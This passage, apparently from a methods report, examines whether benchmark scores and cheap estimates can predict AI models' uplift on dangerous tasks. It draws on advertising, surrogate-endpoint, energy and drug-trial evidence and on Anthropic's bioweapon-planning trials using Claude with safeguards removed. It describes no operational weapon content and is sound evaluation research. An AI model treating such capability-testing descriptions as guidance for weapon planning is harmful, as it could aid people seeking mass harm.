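| Last-click conversions alone, taken at face value | 0.19 |

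Most of the random forest's accuracy comes from last-click conversions, which are a poor measure on their own. Advertisers often treat these conversions as if the ads had caused them all. On average that overstates the effect by a third, but the error varies by industry: the count is 1.2 times the true effect in e-commerce, 1.5 times in retail and twice in travel. Dividing every count by the average of 1.33 would still overstate the effect of travel campaigns by half. The random forest can apply a different correction to each kind of campaign.

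PIE improves decisions less than it improves R². If an advertiser calls a campaign a success when its effect per dollar passes a threshold, the decision based on PIE differs from the decision based on the trial in 8% to 12% of campaigns, compared with 12% to 20% for last-click conversions.

### Why a bad control can be a good predictor

Statistics textbooks warn against adjusting for anything that happens after the treatment. Suppose an analyst estimates an ad's effect on buying by comparing people who saw it with people who did not, and adjusts for whether they clicked on it. Only people who saw the ad could click, so the adjusted comparison is between people who saw it without clicking and people who never saw it. This leaves out any purchases that resulted from clicks. It also adds selection bias, because people who clicked were probably more interested in buying to begin with, and the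 comparison excludes such people only from the group that saw the ad.

PIE can use clicks because random assignment has already measured the effect in every training trial. A feature can be biased as long as it varies with the effect from one campaign to the next, and does so in the same way for campaigns without a trial. In one of Gordon and colleagues' simulations, adding the click-based features raised R² from 0.20 to 0.25 even though clicking had no influence on buying, because the clicks indicated what kind of people had seen the ads.

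By the same reasoning, biased information about AI can serve as a predictor. The average number of messages participants send the chatbot, or users' inflated reports of time saved, could help predict uplift across trials. Within a trial, however, it would be a mistake to compare only participants who sent the same number of messages, because people who are stuck may send more.

One possible predictor of uplift is how often people succeed when they have AI, which a company can sometimes observe without a control group. This success rate is the sum of unaided success and uplift, so its usefulness depends on how the two are correlated. In the simulations, the corresponding feature predicted effects well when campaigns with high unaided sales also had large effects (R² of 0.89 at a correlation of 0.9), but it was almost useless when those campaigns had small effects (0.02 at −0.9), because differences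 in unaided sales offset differences in effects. AI trials may often resemble the second case, since tasks that most people can already do leave little room for improvement.

### Accuracy with fewer trials and new cases

PIE needs many trials. The last column below converts R² into the typical size of the remaining error, as a percentage of the error from always predicting the average.

| Training trials | R² | Remaining error |
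|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | 79% |
| 400 | 0.72 | 53% |
| 1,600 | 0.81 | 44% |
| Full dataset | 0.88 | 35% |

With 50 trials, the predictions are only about a fifth better than using the average, even though each trial is large enough that its result contains little noise.

Gordon and colleagues also measured what happens when the training data lack the kind of campaign to be predicted.

| Campaigns to predict | R² with similar campaigns in training | R² without them |
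|---|---|---|
| New advertisers | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Travel companies | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Campaigns from 2020, using those from 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Ads aimed at new customers, using ads aimed at existing ones | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The fall between years occurred over only a few months, since all the experiments ran between November 2019 and the start of March 2020. Perhaps this is because Christmas shopping differs from shopping in January. The figure for small advertisers is based on only 55 results.

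The 0.72 for new advertisers is probably a fairer summary than the headline 0.88. The main test split the 2,226 results at random, so the model could train on a campaign's page views and then predict the same campaign's purchases. Leaving out whole advertisers prevents this. An analyst of AI uplift would likewise need to leave out whole trials when one trial reports results for several tasks.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

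Medical researchers have to manage with far fewer trials. They often want to replace a slow outcome, such as survival, with a faster one, such as whether a tumour shrinks. The faster measure is called a surrogate endpoint. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out how to test one using several trials that measured both outcomes. For each trial, the researcher estimates the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the final outcome, and then fits a line through these pairs. In the simplest version, the prediction for a new trial is

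predicted effect on outcome = average effect on outcome + slope × (new effect on surrogate − average effect on surrogate).

The trial-level R² is the share of the variance in outcome effects that the line explains. If it is 0.75, a quarter of the variance is unexplained, and enrolling more patients in the new trial cannot remove it.

A surrogate can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments will work. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Those with no detectable cancer left afterwards later relapse or die at less than half the rate of the others. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this early response barely predicted its effect on relapse or death, with a trial-level R² of 0.03. One reason is that patients with milder disease tend to do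 well on both measures, whatever the treatment. Another is that a drug can affect survival in ways the surrogate doesn't capture, for instance through side effects. Doctors may also give stronger follow-up treatment to patients who respond badly, which narrows the difference in survival.

Other surrogates do predict survival well. For one type of breast cancer, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies had a trial-level R² of 0.85 with overall survival, based on eight trials. But such relations can weaken. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease worsens had an R² of 0.98 with overall survival in ten older trials, but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22. To explain the drop, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points to better treatments for patients whose disease has already worsened. It also warns that a drug with a new mechanism may not follow the old relation.

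In the worst case, a treatment improves the surrogate and harms the patient. The US regulator approved two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that such treatment increased the risk of cardiac death. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls this the surrogate paradox. The medical-advice trial by Bean and colleagues found something similar for benchmarks. Models that identified conditions very well by themselves made their users worse at identifying them.

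#### How good a surrogate has to be

There is no natural cut-off for an acceptable R². *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* rates values above 0.9 as excellent and values of 0.25 or less as poor, while *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls the thresholds of Germany's health technology institute arbitrary. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets one confidently predict any benefit on the final outcome.

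As an invented example for AI, suppose a short randomised test of answering biology questions is the surrogate for an eight-week laboratory trial. Suppose also that in past pairs of trials, laboratory uplift on the log-odds scale was 0.8 times the uplift on the questions minus 0.4, give or take 1.2. The lower limit of the predicted laboratory uplift reaches zero when uplift on the questions is 2.0, an odds ratio of 7.4. An odds ratio of 4.2, like the one Zhang and colleagues found, would be too small to predict any laboratory uplift with confidence.

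This surrogate would still require a quick trial, because the medical method uses the treatment's randomised effect on both outcomes. A benchmark score is further removed from the outcome. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted ranking of evidence for surrogates, with biological plausibility at the bottom, associations in individual patients in the middle, and associations between treatment effects across trials at the top. Most evidence for AI benchmarks belongs to the lower two levels. It is plausible that a model with more biological knowledge helps novices more, and Chang and colleagues found that people do somewhat better on questions the model gets right. Evidence at the top level would have to show that models with higher scores produce more uplift in trials.

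#### Getting by with few trials

Buyse and colleagues had only four trials of ovarian cancer treatment, too few for their method, so they divided the two larger trials by treatment centre. This gave them 50 data points and a trial-level R² of 0.94. In their simulations with ten very small trials, the standard fitting procedure failed to reach an answer in 18% of runs when effects varied widely between trials, and in 56% when they varied little. A single trial can give the ratio of the two effects, but no prediction interval.

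Researchers could divide an AI trial too, but dividing it by site would not help, because everyone would have used the same models. Dividing it by task would show how uplift varies between tasks, which might help predict uplift on a new task.

### The proposal for AI

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to do for AI models roughly what PIE does for advertising campaigns. They would regress the uplift ratio U on scores from several public benchmarks:

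U ~ β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + … + βₙ × benchmark n.

Each coefficient β is the change in predicted uplift when that score rises by one point and the others stay the same. Developers would use the equation to estimate uplift for minor new versions of a model, and keep human trials for spot checks and for versions whose predicted uplift passes a preset threshold. The benchmarks would depend on the type of danger. For biology they might include graduate-level exams and a test of how reliably the model follows instructions, and for cyberattacks they might include programming and exploit-writing tests.

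Vaccaro and colleagues do not fit their equation to data, and it would need changes first. It has no constant term, so for a model that scored zero on everything it would predict a ratio of 0 (meaning that access to the model stopped everyone from succeeding), when it should sensibly predict 1. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and adding a constant would fix this. The regression also cannot include an infinite ratio, which they use to flag a new capability.

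#### Their test for stand-in tasks

Researchers can't ask people to build a weapon, so they use safe tasks that resemble dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring each task on a set of qualities (18 in their example), such as complexity and the biology knowledge required, and using the scores to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would measure uplift on pairs of safe tasks and check whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other before relying on a safe task to predict uplift on a dangerous one.

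The standard for passing is unclear. The main text suggests an R² above 0.25 on new data, but the appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. Just meeting the first threshold would reduce the typical prediction error by 13%, and just meeting the second would reduce it by 3%. An R² of exactly 0.25 would count as poor on the cancer researchers' scale.

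Even this low standard takes many trials to check. Researchers would need about 120 pairs of tasks, with uplift measured on both tasks in each pair, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.25 from zero. A correlation of 0.5 would take about 30 pairs. The worked example in the appendix uses illustrative numbers. It gives a stand-in task an 88% chance of passing, but it would also give two tasks with no similarity a 68% chance.

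### Testing the proposal against the trials that exist

Vaccaro and colleagues' own review shows how little data there is to fit. It lists nine evaluations of AI on harmful tasks, five of which report an uplift ratio. Two of those five tested several models, so there are nine ratios, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5.

A regression can appear to fit nine results well even if the benchmarks have no relation to uplift. Four such benchmarks would explain half of the variation on average, and eight would explain all of it. Only predictions for models left out of the fitting would reveal that the fit was spurious. With its smallest training set, which had more than five times as many trials, PIE achieved an R² of only 0.37.

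#### Unlike outcomes in one column

The nine ratios also measure different things. Some studies scored written plans for acquiring or using biological weapons, one scored answers to research tasks, and another scored attempts to reconstruct a virus. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32 in three of the studies, and Claude Opus 4 had ratios of 2.5 and 1.82 in two.

A model's benchmark scores are the same whichever study it appears in, so they cannot explain why its results differ between studies. On a logarithmic scale, the variance between results for the same model is a little over half of the variance among all nine ratios, so even perfect benchmarks would explain less than half of the variation. This is a rough calculation from very few numbers, but it suggests the choice of task and scoring matters about as much as the choice of model.

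Adding a separate constant for each study would remove the differences between studies. But then only the two studies that tested more than one model could provide any evidence about the effect of benchmark scores.

#### Noisy results

The advertising trials had millions of users, while AI trials typically have about a hundred. Active Site's laboratory result has a standard error of about 0.65 on the logarithm of the ratio. If every trial were that noisy, and the true ratios of different models typically differed from the average by a factor of 1.5, a method that predicted the true uplift perfectly would have an R² of only about 0.28 against the measured results. Researchers could easily reject a good predictor, or choose a bad one that happened to match the noise.

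Small trials also make it risky to take a predictor from the same participants as the result. PIE uses the share of targeted users who bought to help predict an effect, but the researchers calculated that effect partly from the same share. Gordon and colleagues accept that this could inflate R², but expect little harm with millions of users. In Active Site's trial, four people with AI completed the core tasks. One more success would have raised both the success rate with AI and the measured uplift, so the two would seem related even if the underlying success rate and uplift were not.

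#### Benchmarks that rise together

Newer models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark. Vaccaro and colleagues cite evidence that even scores on safety benchmarks largely follow general capability. Because scores tend to rise together, it is hard to tell which benchmark matters for uplift.

For example, suppose that with each new model, scores on a biology exam and a programming test both rise by 10 points and uplift rises by 5 points. These data fit equally well whether uplift depends only on biology, only on programming, or equally on both. If the next model also gains 10 points on each test, all three explanations predict 5 more points of uplift. But if a developer trains a model specifically in biology, so that it gains 20 points on the exam and none on the programming test, the three explanations predict gains in uplift of 10, 0 and 5 points respectively.

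Real benchmark scores are not perfectly correlated, but a high correlation has nearly the same effect. If two scores have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is about three times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. Adding more benchmarks does not help much, because too few models with different strengths have been tested in trials.

Anything else that changes over time causes the same problem. If people become more skilled at using chatbots, later trials may find more uplift partly for that reason, but the increase would be attributed in the regression to benchmark scores.

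### What one predictor and a strong prior can deliver

With few trials, an equation with fewer predictors can predict better than one with more. Gordon and colleagues simulated 50 trials, using half to fit the equation and half to test it. The R² was 0.39 with one predictor and 0.26 with four. With 1,000 trials, the difference almost disappeared. The extra predictors carried little information in this simulation, and useful ones would have done better. But an analyst with few trials cannot tell which predictors are useful.

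For AI, the single predictor could be an average of several relevant benchmarks. Averaging would not show which benchmark matters, but the data could not show that anyway. The analyst can also use a Bayesian analysis that starts from a stated range of plausible slopes (the prior).

Suppose four trials of the same task tested models with average scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70, and gave log odds ratios of 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 1.2. Each result contains trial noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, and each model's true uplift also differs by about 0.3 from the line relating uplift to score. Before seeing the results, the analyst expected the log odds ratio to rise by about 0.2 for every 10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the predictions for a new model that scores 75.

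| | Slope per 10 points | Predicted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trials alone | 0.32 (−0.12 to 0.76) | 3.5 | 1.1 to 11 |
| Four trials and the prior | 0.22 (0.04 to 0.40) | 2.8 | 1.2 to 6.6 |

The trials alone cannot show that higher-scoring models produce more uplift. Adding the prior makes the prediction noticeably more precise, but five-sixths of the weight in the new slope then comes from the prior. If the analyst's expectation is wrong, the narrower interval is misleading, so readers need to see both rows.

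The method is more useful for the minor versions that Vaccaro and colleagues have in mind. Suppose the model that scores 75 is an update of the one that scored 70. If both differ from the line by the same amount, the analyst only has to predict the effect of five more points. The predicted change in the odds ratio is a rise of 2% to 22% with the prior, and anything from a 6% fall to a 46% rise from the four trials alone. The level of uplift remains much less certain than the change, because the older model's trial result could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction.

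So the regression could help a developer judge whether an update is likely to have changed uplift much, even when it cannot estimate the uplift precisely. That judgement would be wrong if the developer had gained the five points by training the model for those benchmarks. A spot check with human participants could reveal this, but only if it were large enough to detect such a small change.

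## When a correction holds outside the cases it was fitted on

The prediction for a model that scores 75 used a line fitted to trials of models that scored between 40 and 70, on the assumption that the same line describes the new model. Every calibration needs a similar assumption, because its purpose is to estimate uplift where no trial has been run. Applying a relation learned in one set of cases to another is called transport. Statisticians have worked out the conditions under which it succeeds, and other fields have tried it often enough to have a record of failures.

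### Four conditions

Let θ again be a model's true uplift, and write z for the features an analyst knows about the model, such as its benchmark scores. The features predict part of the uplift and leave a remainder, r:

θ = f(z) + r.

The analyst learns f from tested models (D = 1) and applies it to untested ones (D = 0). The same notation applies when correcting a cheap estimate, with the gap b in place of θ. Subtracting an average gap is the simplest case, in which f is a constant. The prediction for an untested model is right on average if four conditions hold.

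| Condition | In symbols | Can data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation: the same features go with the same uplift in both sets | f is the same for D = 1 and D = 0 | Only among tested models |
| Range: the new model's features lie within the range of the tested ones | Pr(D = 1 given z) > 0 at the new model's z | Yes, for recorded features |
| Selection: the choice of models for trials is unrelated to what the features leave unexplained | E[r given z, D = 1] = E[r given z, D = 0] | Not from the existing trials |
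| Same measurement: the analyst measures the features in the same way | z = m(model), with the same procedure m in both sets | Largely, by remeasuring a tested model |

An analyst can partly test the same-relation condition by leaving out a whole group of trials and predicting their results from the others. Gordon and colleagues did this, and their method lost accuracy on new advertisers. A good result shows that the relation holds across the tested cases, but the untested ones could still differ. In *Improving trial generalizability using observational studies*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020) state a similar condition for patients, that people with the same recorded characteristics must respond equally well on average, whether or not they would join a trial. The researchers call this condition "not verifiable based on the observed data" and leave subject experts to judge it.

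The range condition is the easiest to check when there is a single score. It is harder to check with several features, because a new model can fall within the range on each one and still be an unusual combination, such as strong in biology but weak in programming.

The selection condition can fail without any sign in the data. Suppose companies run trials only on models that have alarmed their own red teams. These models will tend to produce more uplift than other models with the same benchmark scores. A line fitted to the trials will match their results but overestimate uplift for all the other models. More trials of alarming models would make the line more precise without correcting this error. Companies could correct it by running some trials on models chosen at random, or at least for unrelated reasons.

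Keeping the measurement the same matters because small changes in procedure can have a large effect. Chang and colleagues roughly halved the gap in their study by letting the models answer freely. An analyst who has changed the procedure can run the new version on an old model and see whether the score changes.

### Two curves that fit equally well

The range condition matters because relations that agree where there are trials can disagree elsewhere. Suppose trials have tested models with benchmark scores of 40% to 70%, and consider two relations between score and uplift, in percentage points:

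straight line: uplift = 0.6 × score − 18

S-shaped curve: uplift = 30 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.0924 × (score − 55))).

The curve levels off at 30 points, as it might if some people could not carry out even perfect advice.

| Benchmark score | Uplift, straight line | Uplift, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| 60% | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| 70% | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 95% | 39.0 | 29.3 |

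Between 40% and 70%, the two differ by at most about half a point, so a trial in that range would need tens of thousands of people per group to tell them apart. At 95% they differ by almost 10 points, and about 200 people per group could be enough.

The usual prediction interval gives little warning of this. With one trial at each of the four lower scores, the interval around the line is about 1.6 times as wide at a score of 95% as at 70%. The extra width allows for error in the slope, but the calculation assumes that the relation is straight. The line is also not always the more alarming choice, because a curve that rose steeply above 70% would fit the trials just as well and would predict more than 39 points.

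### Which differences matter

A new case always differs from the old ones in many ways, and most of the differences are harmless. The ones that matter are those that change the effect. Suppose a chatbot raises novices' success rate by 20 points and experienced workers' by 5. A trial in which 80% of participants are novices will find an average uplift of 17 points. In a workplace where 30% are novices, the uplift should be

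0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points.

We can take the effect in each experience group from the trial and each group's share of the new population from a simple survey. This requires no second trial, provided that experience is what changes the effect.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show how this calculation goes wrong when the recorded feature is only a proxy for the one that matters. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York. The effect depends on age, which the researchers didn't record, but they did record language skill, which is related to age. New Yorkers have a different level of language skill. If this is because they differ in age, the effect will differ too, and the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If they are the same age but learned the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and adjusting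 for skill would introduce an error. The recorded data can look identical in both situations, so the analyst has to know why the two populations differ.

A benchmark score is like language skill. It correlates with a model's ability to help people, but a higher score predicts more uplift only if that ability has also risen.

Pearl and Bareinboim's general method is to draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every mechanism that might work differently in the new population. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both populations. One can then work out from the diagram whether the trial result transfers and which adjustment it needs. If every mechanism is marked, the trial contributes nothing. Nobody knows enough about AI uplift to draw such a diagram with confidence, but attempting one would at least make the assumptions explicit.

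### Ten energy trials and the next hundred

The best evidence on the selection condition comes from an American energy-saving programme. The company Opower mailed households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours', much like the water-saving letters near Atlanta. The letters were easy to withhold from a random control group, so nearly every electricity company that bought the programme also ran a trial. By February 2013, 111 trials had included 8.6 million households. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used household records from the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the 101 that followed.

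This looked like a favourable case. The ten sites were spread around the country and included 508,000 households, and the letters were much the same everywhere. Allcott also had data on characteristics that might change the effect, such as income, electric heating and swimming pools. He adjusted for differences between the early and late sites in two ways, by reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones and by fitting a linear equation.

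| | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| First ten sites | 1.7% |
| Prediction for later sites, by reweighting | 1.67% |
| Prediction for later sites, by linear equation | 1.92% |
| Actual average at later sites | 1.26% |

Both predictions were too high, and the linear adjustment increased the error. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and they were more common at the later sites (36% of homes, compared with 12%). The equation therefore raised the prediction, although the true effect was lower. Allcott also predicted the effect at each of the 101 sites separately, and found no correlation with the actual effects.

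The errors were too large to be explained by chance in which sites came first. The effects at the 111 sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the average of ten sites chosen at random would typically have been off by about 0.14 points, whereas the smaller of the two errors was 0.41. Poor overlap between the early and later sites does not seem to explain the errors either. By a common rule of thumb, 97 of the 101 later sites were similar enough to the early ones on the continuous characteristics used in the prediction.

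Allcott attributes the error mainly to how sites came to join. Electricity companies in wealthier and more environmentally minded areas were keener to adopt the programme, and their customers also responded more strongly. Many companies began with their heaviest users, who had more to save. Investor-owned companies tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they trusted the company less. Starting with the most responsive customers is good value for money, but these patterns of joining made the early trials a poor guide to the later ones. Allcott doubts that even all 111 trials allow an unbiased prediction for the whole country.

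Comparing the control groups at the old and new sites would not have shown whether the effect would carry over. Allcott points out that similar results without the treatment are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, because whether an effect carries over depends only on the difference that the treatment makes. Two groups of people who do equally well without an AI model may still gain very different amounts from using one.

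Trials are still worth using despite this result, because Allcott found that carrying over trial results from other sites gave more accurate estimates than a non-experimental analysis of the site itself. But the confident prediction from ten good trials was too high by a third to a half, and no AI task has that many good trials.

### Copying drug trials with insurance records

The RCT-DUPLICATE project examined how the gap between a cheap method and a trial varies from case to case. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the project's attempts to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the team selected patients from the claims who would have qualified for it and had started one of the drugs being compared. They matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics and registered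 the plan before looking at outcomes. They chose trials that seemed possible to copy, so the results show what the method can do in good conditions.

Most of the results are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events such as heart attacks occur in the two groups. A ratio below 1 favours the drug being tested. The team also sorted the trials by how closely they could copy each one's design using the claims data.

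| | All 32 trials | 16 close copies | 16 looser copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the trial results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

The average gap was almost exactly zero, so there was no general bias to subtract. But individual gaps ranged over about ±0.38 on the logarithmic scale, so a claims estimate could differ from its trial by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Part of this variation is noise in the two studies, but most of the drugs' effects were smaller than a factor of 1.5. The correlation also depends heavily on a few extreme results. Removing one or two possible outliers moved it to between 0.44 and 0.86.

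The looser copies often failed to match their trials because they estimated a different effect. Several trials of lung drugs required patients to stop their existing medication on the day they joined, which can make them temporarily worse. Few patients in ordinary care change treatment that way. One of these trials, IMPACT, found a hazard ratio of 0.85, while the claims data gave 1.13, an effect in the opposite direction, though each may be right for the effect it estimates. In other trials, patients began treatment in hospital, where claims do not record drugs, so the copies missed the first days of treatment.

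The team defined a close copy after the project was under way, so hindsight may have exaggerated the contrast. A fairer test is to predict trials before they finish. According to the Duke-Margolis Institute's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), the team has done this for seven trials, including two of the original 32. Results are available for six, and in four the claims estimate was inside the trial's interval. One of the two misses was a looser copy. The other, on treatments for blood clots, was meant to be a close copy, but the claims estimate was 0.67 and the trial's was 0.44.

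Wang and Schneeweiss also ran checks, similar to the known zeros used for calibration, on outcomes where they already knew roughly what the drugs do. The claims data gave the expected answer for 83% of these outcomes, but the checks did not predict well which copies would fail. Four of the five pairs that disagreed most, relative to their noise, had passed. Checking an outcome such as pneumonia can reveal differences between the patients who take each drug, but not whether the trial and the copy estimate different effects.

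For AI, this suggests recording how closely each cheap estimate matches its reference trial in people, task, comparison and outcome. A forecast of the trial's own result matches more closely than a survey about the value of a month's work. If the gap between estimate and trial result varies less among close matches, an analyst can estimate γ for them separately and get a narrower prediction interval. That correction would then apply only to new estimates that are equally close to the trial one would have run.

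### Benchmark, expand, calibrate

To support extending a drug's approval to another disease without a new trial, researchers can first check that an observational method reproduces the existing trial's results, then apply it to the new patients. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* describes an example with two kinds of blood-pressure drug, in which investigators reproduced trial findings for patients with moderate kidney disease before extending the analysis to patients with advanced disease.

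Wang, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark, Expand, and Calibration (BenchExCal) Trial Emulation Approach*, add a correction. Their method has three steps:

1. Benchmark: copy the completed trial in a database and measure the divergence, which is the database estimate minus the trial result. If it is large, improve the design or stop.
2. Expand: use the same data and methods to estimate the effect for the new use.
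3. Calibrate: subtract the divergence, after rescaling it, and see how far the conclusion depends on it.

Suppose the trial of the first use found a hazard ratio of 0.80 and the database gave 0.90, so the database overstated the ratio by a factor of 1.125. For the new use, the database gives 0.85, so the corrected ratio is 0.85 ÷ 1.125, or 0.76. If all three estimates have a standard error of 0.06 on the logarithmic scale, the 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.93, and the drug appears to work.

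This interval allows for noise in the three studies, but not for any true change in the divergence between the first use and the second. In the gap model, it sets γ to zero, because nobody can estimate a spread from one case. Wang and colleagues address this by finding a tipping point, the divergence at which the conclusion would change. Here the interval would include 1 if the database overstated the second ratio by a factor of less than about 1.04. Someone then has to judge whether the factor could plausibly fall from 1.125 to 1.04. The gaps in RCT-DUPLICATE suggest it could, although gaps for the same drug may vary less than gaps for different drugs.

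The rescaling is harder to defend because bias does not grow when a study gets smaller, though rescaling might make sense for noise. Wang and colleagues multiply the divergence by the standard error of the second database study divided by that of the first. If the second study has a quarter as many patients, its standard error is about twice as large, and so is the correction.

The team plans to test the method on five pairs of trials. Some pairs are closely related, such as trials of a drug that prevents blood clots after hip replacement and after knee replacement. Others differ in both the patients and the comparison drug. The webinar slides report the first results, for the diabetes drug semaglutide. The team benchmarked the claims against a trial of the injected form and then predicted the result of a trial of the tablet. Two standard ways of adjusting for differences between patients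 gave small divergences in opposite directions, +0.10 and −0.12 on the rescaled measure. One correction therefore lowered the prediction for the tablet and the other raised it, which was the wrong direction. In a later trial of the tablet, the uncorrected prediction was 0.85 and the result was 0.86, so there was almost nothing to correct. The slides label the step from the divergence in the first trial to the divergence in the second "Untestable assumption!".

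An analyst who subtracts the gap for one AI model from the estimate for the next does the same thing. The tipping point is worth using here because it requires no estimate of γ. If developers report a 50% time saving and the decision only requires the true saving to be above zero, the conclusion holds for any gap below 50 points. The gap in METR's first trial was 39 points, only 11 points below that limit.

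### Discarding estimates that contradict a trial

Instead of correcting a biased estimate, one can use the trial to throw it out. Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*, start with several observational estimates that cover everyone of interest and a trial that covers only some groups. In each group that the trial covers, they calculate

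difference between the two estimates ÷ √(SE² of the observational estimate + SE² of the trial).

They discard any observational estimate for which this is too large in either direction. The cutoff is 2.24 if the trial covers one group, and rises with the number of groups. For a group outside the trial, they report an interval from the lowest lower limit among the remaining estimates to the highest upper limit.

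The method assumes that at least one of the estimates is right for every group, inside and outside the trial, but it assumes nothing about the size or pattern of the biases. If that assumption holds, the final interval contains the true effect at least 95% of the time in large samples. Passing the test does not prove that an estimate is right, so the interval has to include all the estimates that pass instead of averaging them.

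Hussain and colleagues tested this on data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial of hormone therapy alongside an observational study. They hid the trial results for some groups of women and created extra, deliberately biased versions of the observational study. They checked how often each method's interval contained the hidden trial estimate across 1,184 tasks.

| Method | Contains the hidden estimate | Average width |
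|---|---|---|
| Average all the studies | 3% | 26 points |
| Discard, then average the survivors | 28% | 5.8 points |
| Discard, then cover all the survivors | 45% | 8.1 points |
| Use only the study with no added bias | 44% | 6.8 points |

All the percentages are far below 95%, partly because the hidden trial estimates are noisy. The last row is the useful benchmark, since it shows how well a researcher could do by knowing which study to trust. The method did about as well without that knowledge. But the researchers had added the bias themselves and made sure that the candidates included a study without it.

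Bad estimates can pass a check against a small trial, because a noisy result is compatible with a wide range of estimates. The table applies the method's limit of 2.24 to two outcomes from Active Site's laboratory trial and shows how often a biased cheap estimate would pass, even if the estimate had no noise of its own.

| Cheap estimate overstates the odds ratio by | Survives, all three core tasks (SE 0.69) | Survives, growing cells (SE 0.34) |
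|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 89% | 58% |
| A factor of 3 | 74% | 16% |
| A factor of 5 | 46% | 1% |

On the core tasks, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three would pass the test about three times out of four. Noise in the cheap estimate makes passing even more likely, so the least precise methods pass most easily. The final interval then has to cover all the methods that pass, and may be too wide to be useful.

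For AI, it is hard to accept the assumption that one candidate is right when the candidates are raw self-reports, forecasts and benchmark scores, because these have missed by so much. The assumption is more reasonable for a set of competing corrections. No realistic set of trials on models scoring between 40% and 70% would rule out either the straight line or the S-shaped curve. For a model that scores 95%, the method would therefore report an interval that includes everything from 29 to 39 points, and reporting that range is more honest than choosing one curve. But if uplift rises steeply once scores pass 70%, both curves are wrong, and no trial on a model scoring below 70% would have ruled them out.

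## What trials of several models under one protocol show

The most direct way to learn whether a result carries over from one model to another is to put both through the same trial. If the people, task and scoring stay fixed and chance decides who gets which model, any difference beyond noise must come from the models. The group without AI also drops out of the comparison:

uplift of new model − uplift of old model = average result with new model − average result with old model.

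When two models are compared with the same control group, noise in that group doesn't affect the estimated change in uplift between them, so a trial can often measure this change more precisely than the uplift of either model. Each trial covers only one kind of task, though, and a trend on one task may not hold on another.

### Anthropic's biology trials

Anthropic has repeated the same kinds of trial on successive Claude models and published the results in system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a planning trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.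 In a second trial, on virology, participants write a laboratory protocol.

Vaccaro and colleagues list the published uplift ratios.

| Model | Planning, first report | Planning, later report | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 1.7 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | | 1.97 |

Within each report, newer models produced more uplift. But an analyst who took 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the first report and 1.7 for Sonnet 4 from the later one would conclude that uplift had fallen, although the later report alone shows a rise from 1.5 to 1.7.

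#### One model, two results

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two planning ratios differ by a factor of 1.4, which noise could easily explain. *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, gives the scores behind Opus 4's ratio as 63% ± 13% with the model and 25% ± 13% without it. If the ± figures are standard deviations between participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% margins of error, the interval is 1.4 to 4.4. With that much noise, two trials of the same model would differ by a factor of 1.4 or more between a quarter and a half of the time.

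A change in the protocol could have the same effect. Suppose people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37.5% in both trials, but the control group scored 18% in the first and 25% in the second, perhaps because the second group contained better researchers. The ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.5. Different graders or a revised rubric could also change the ratio.

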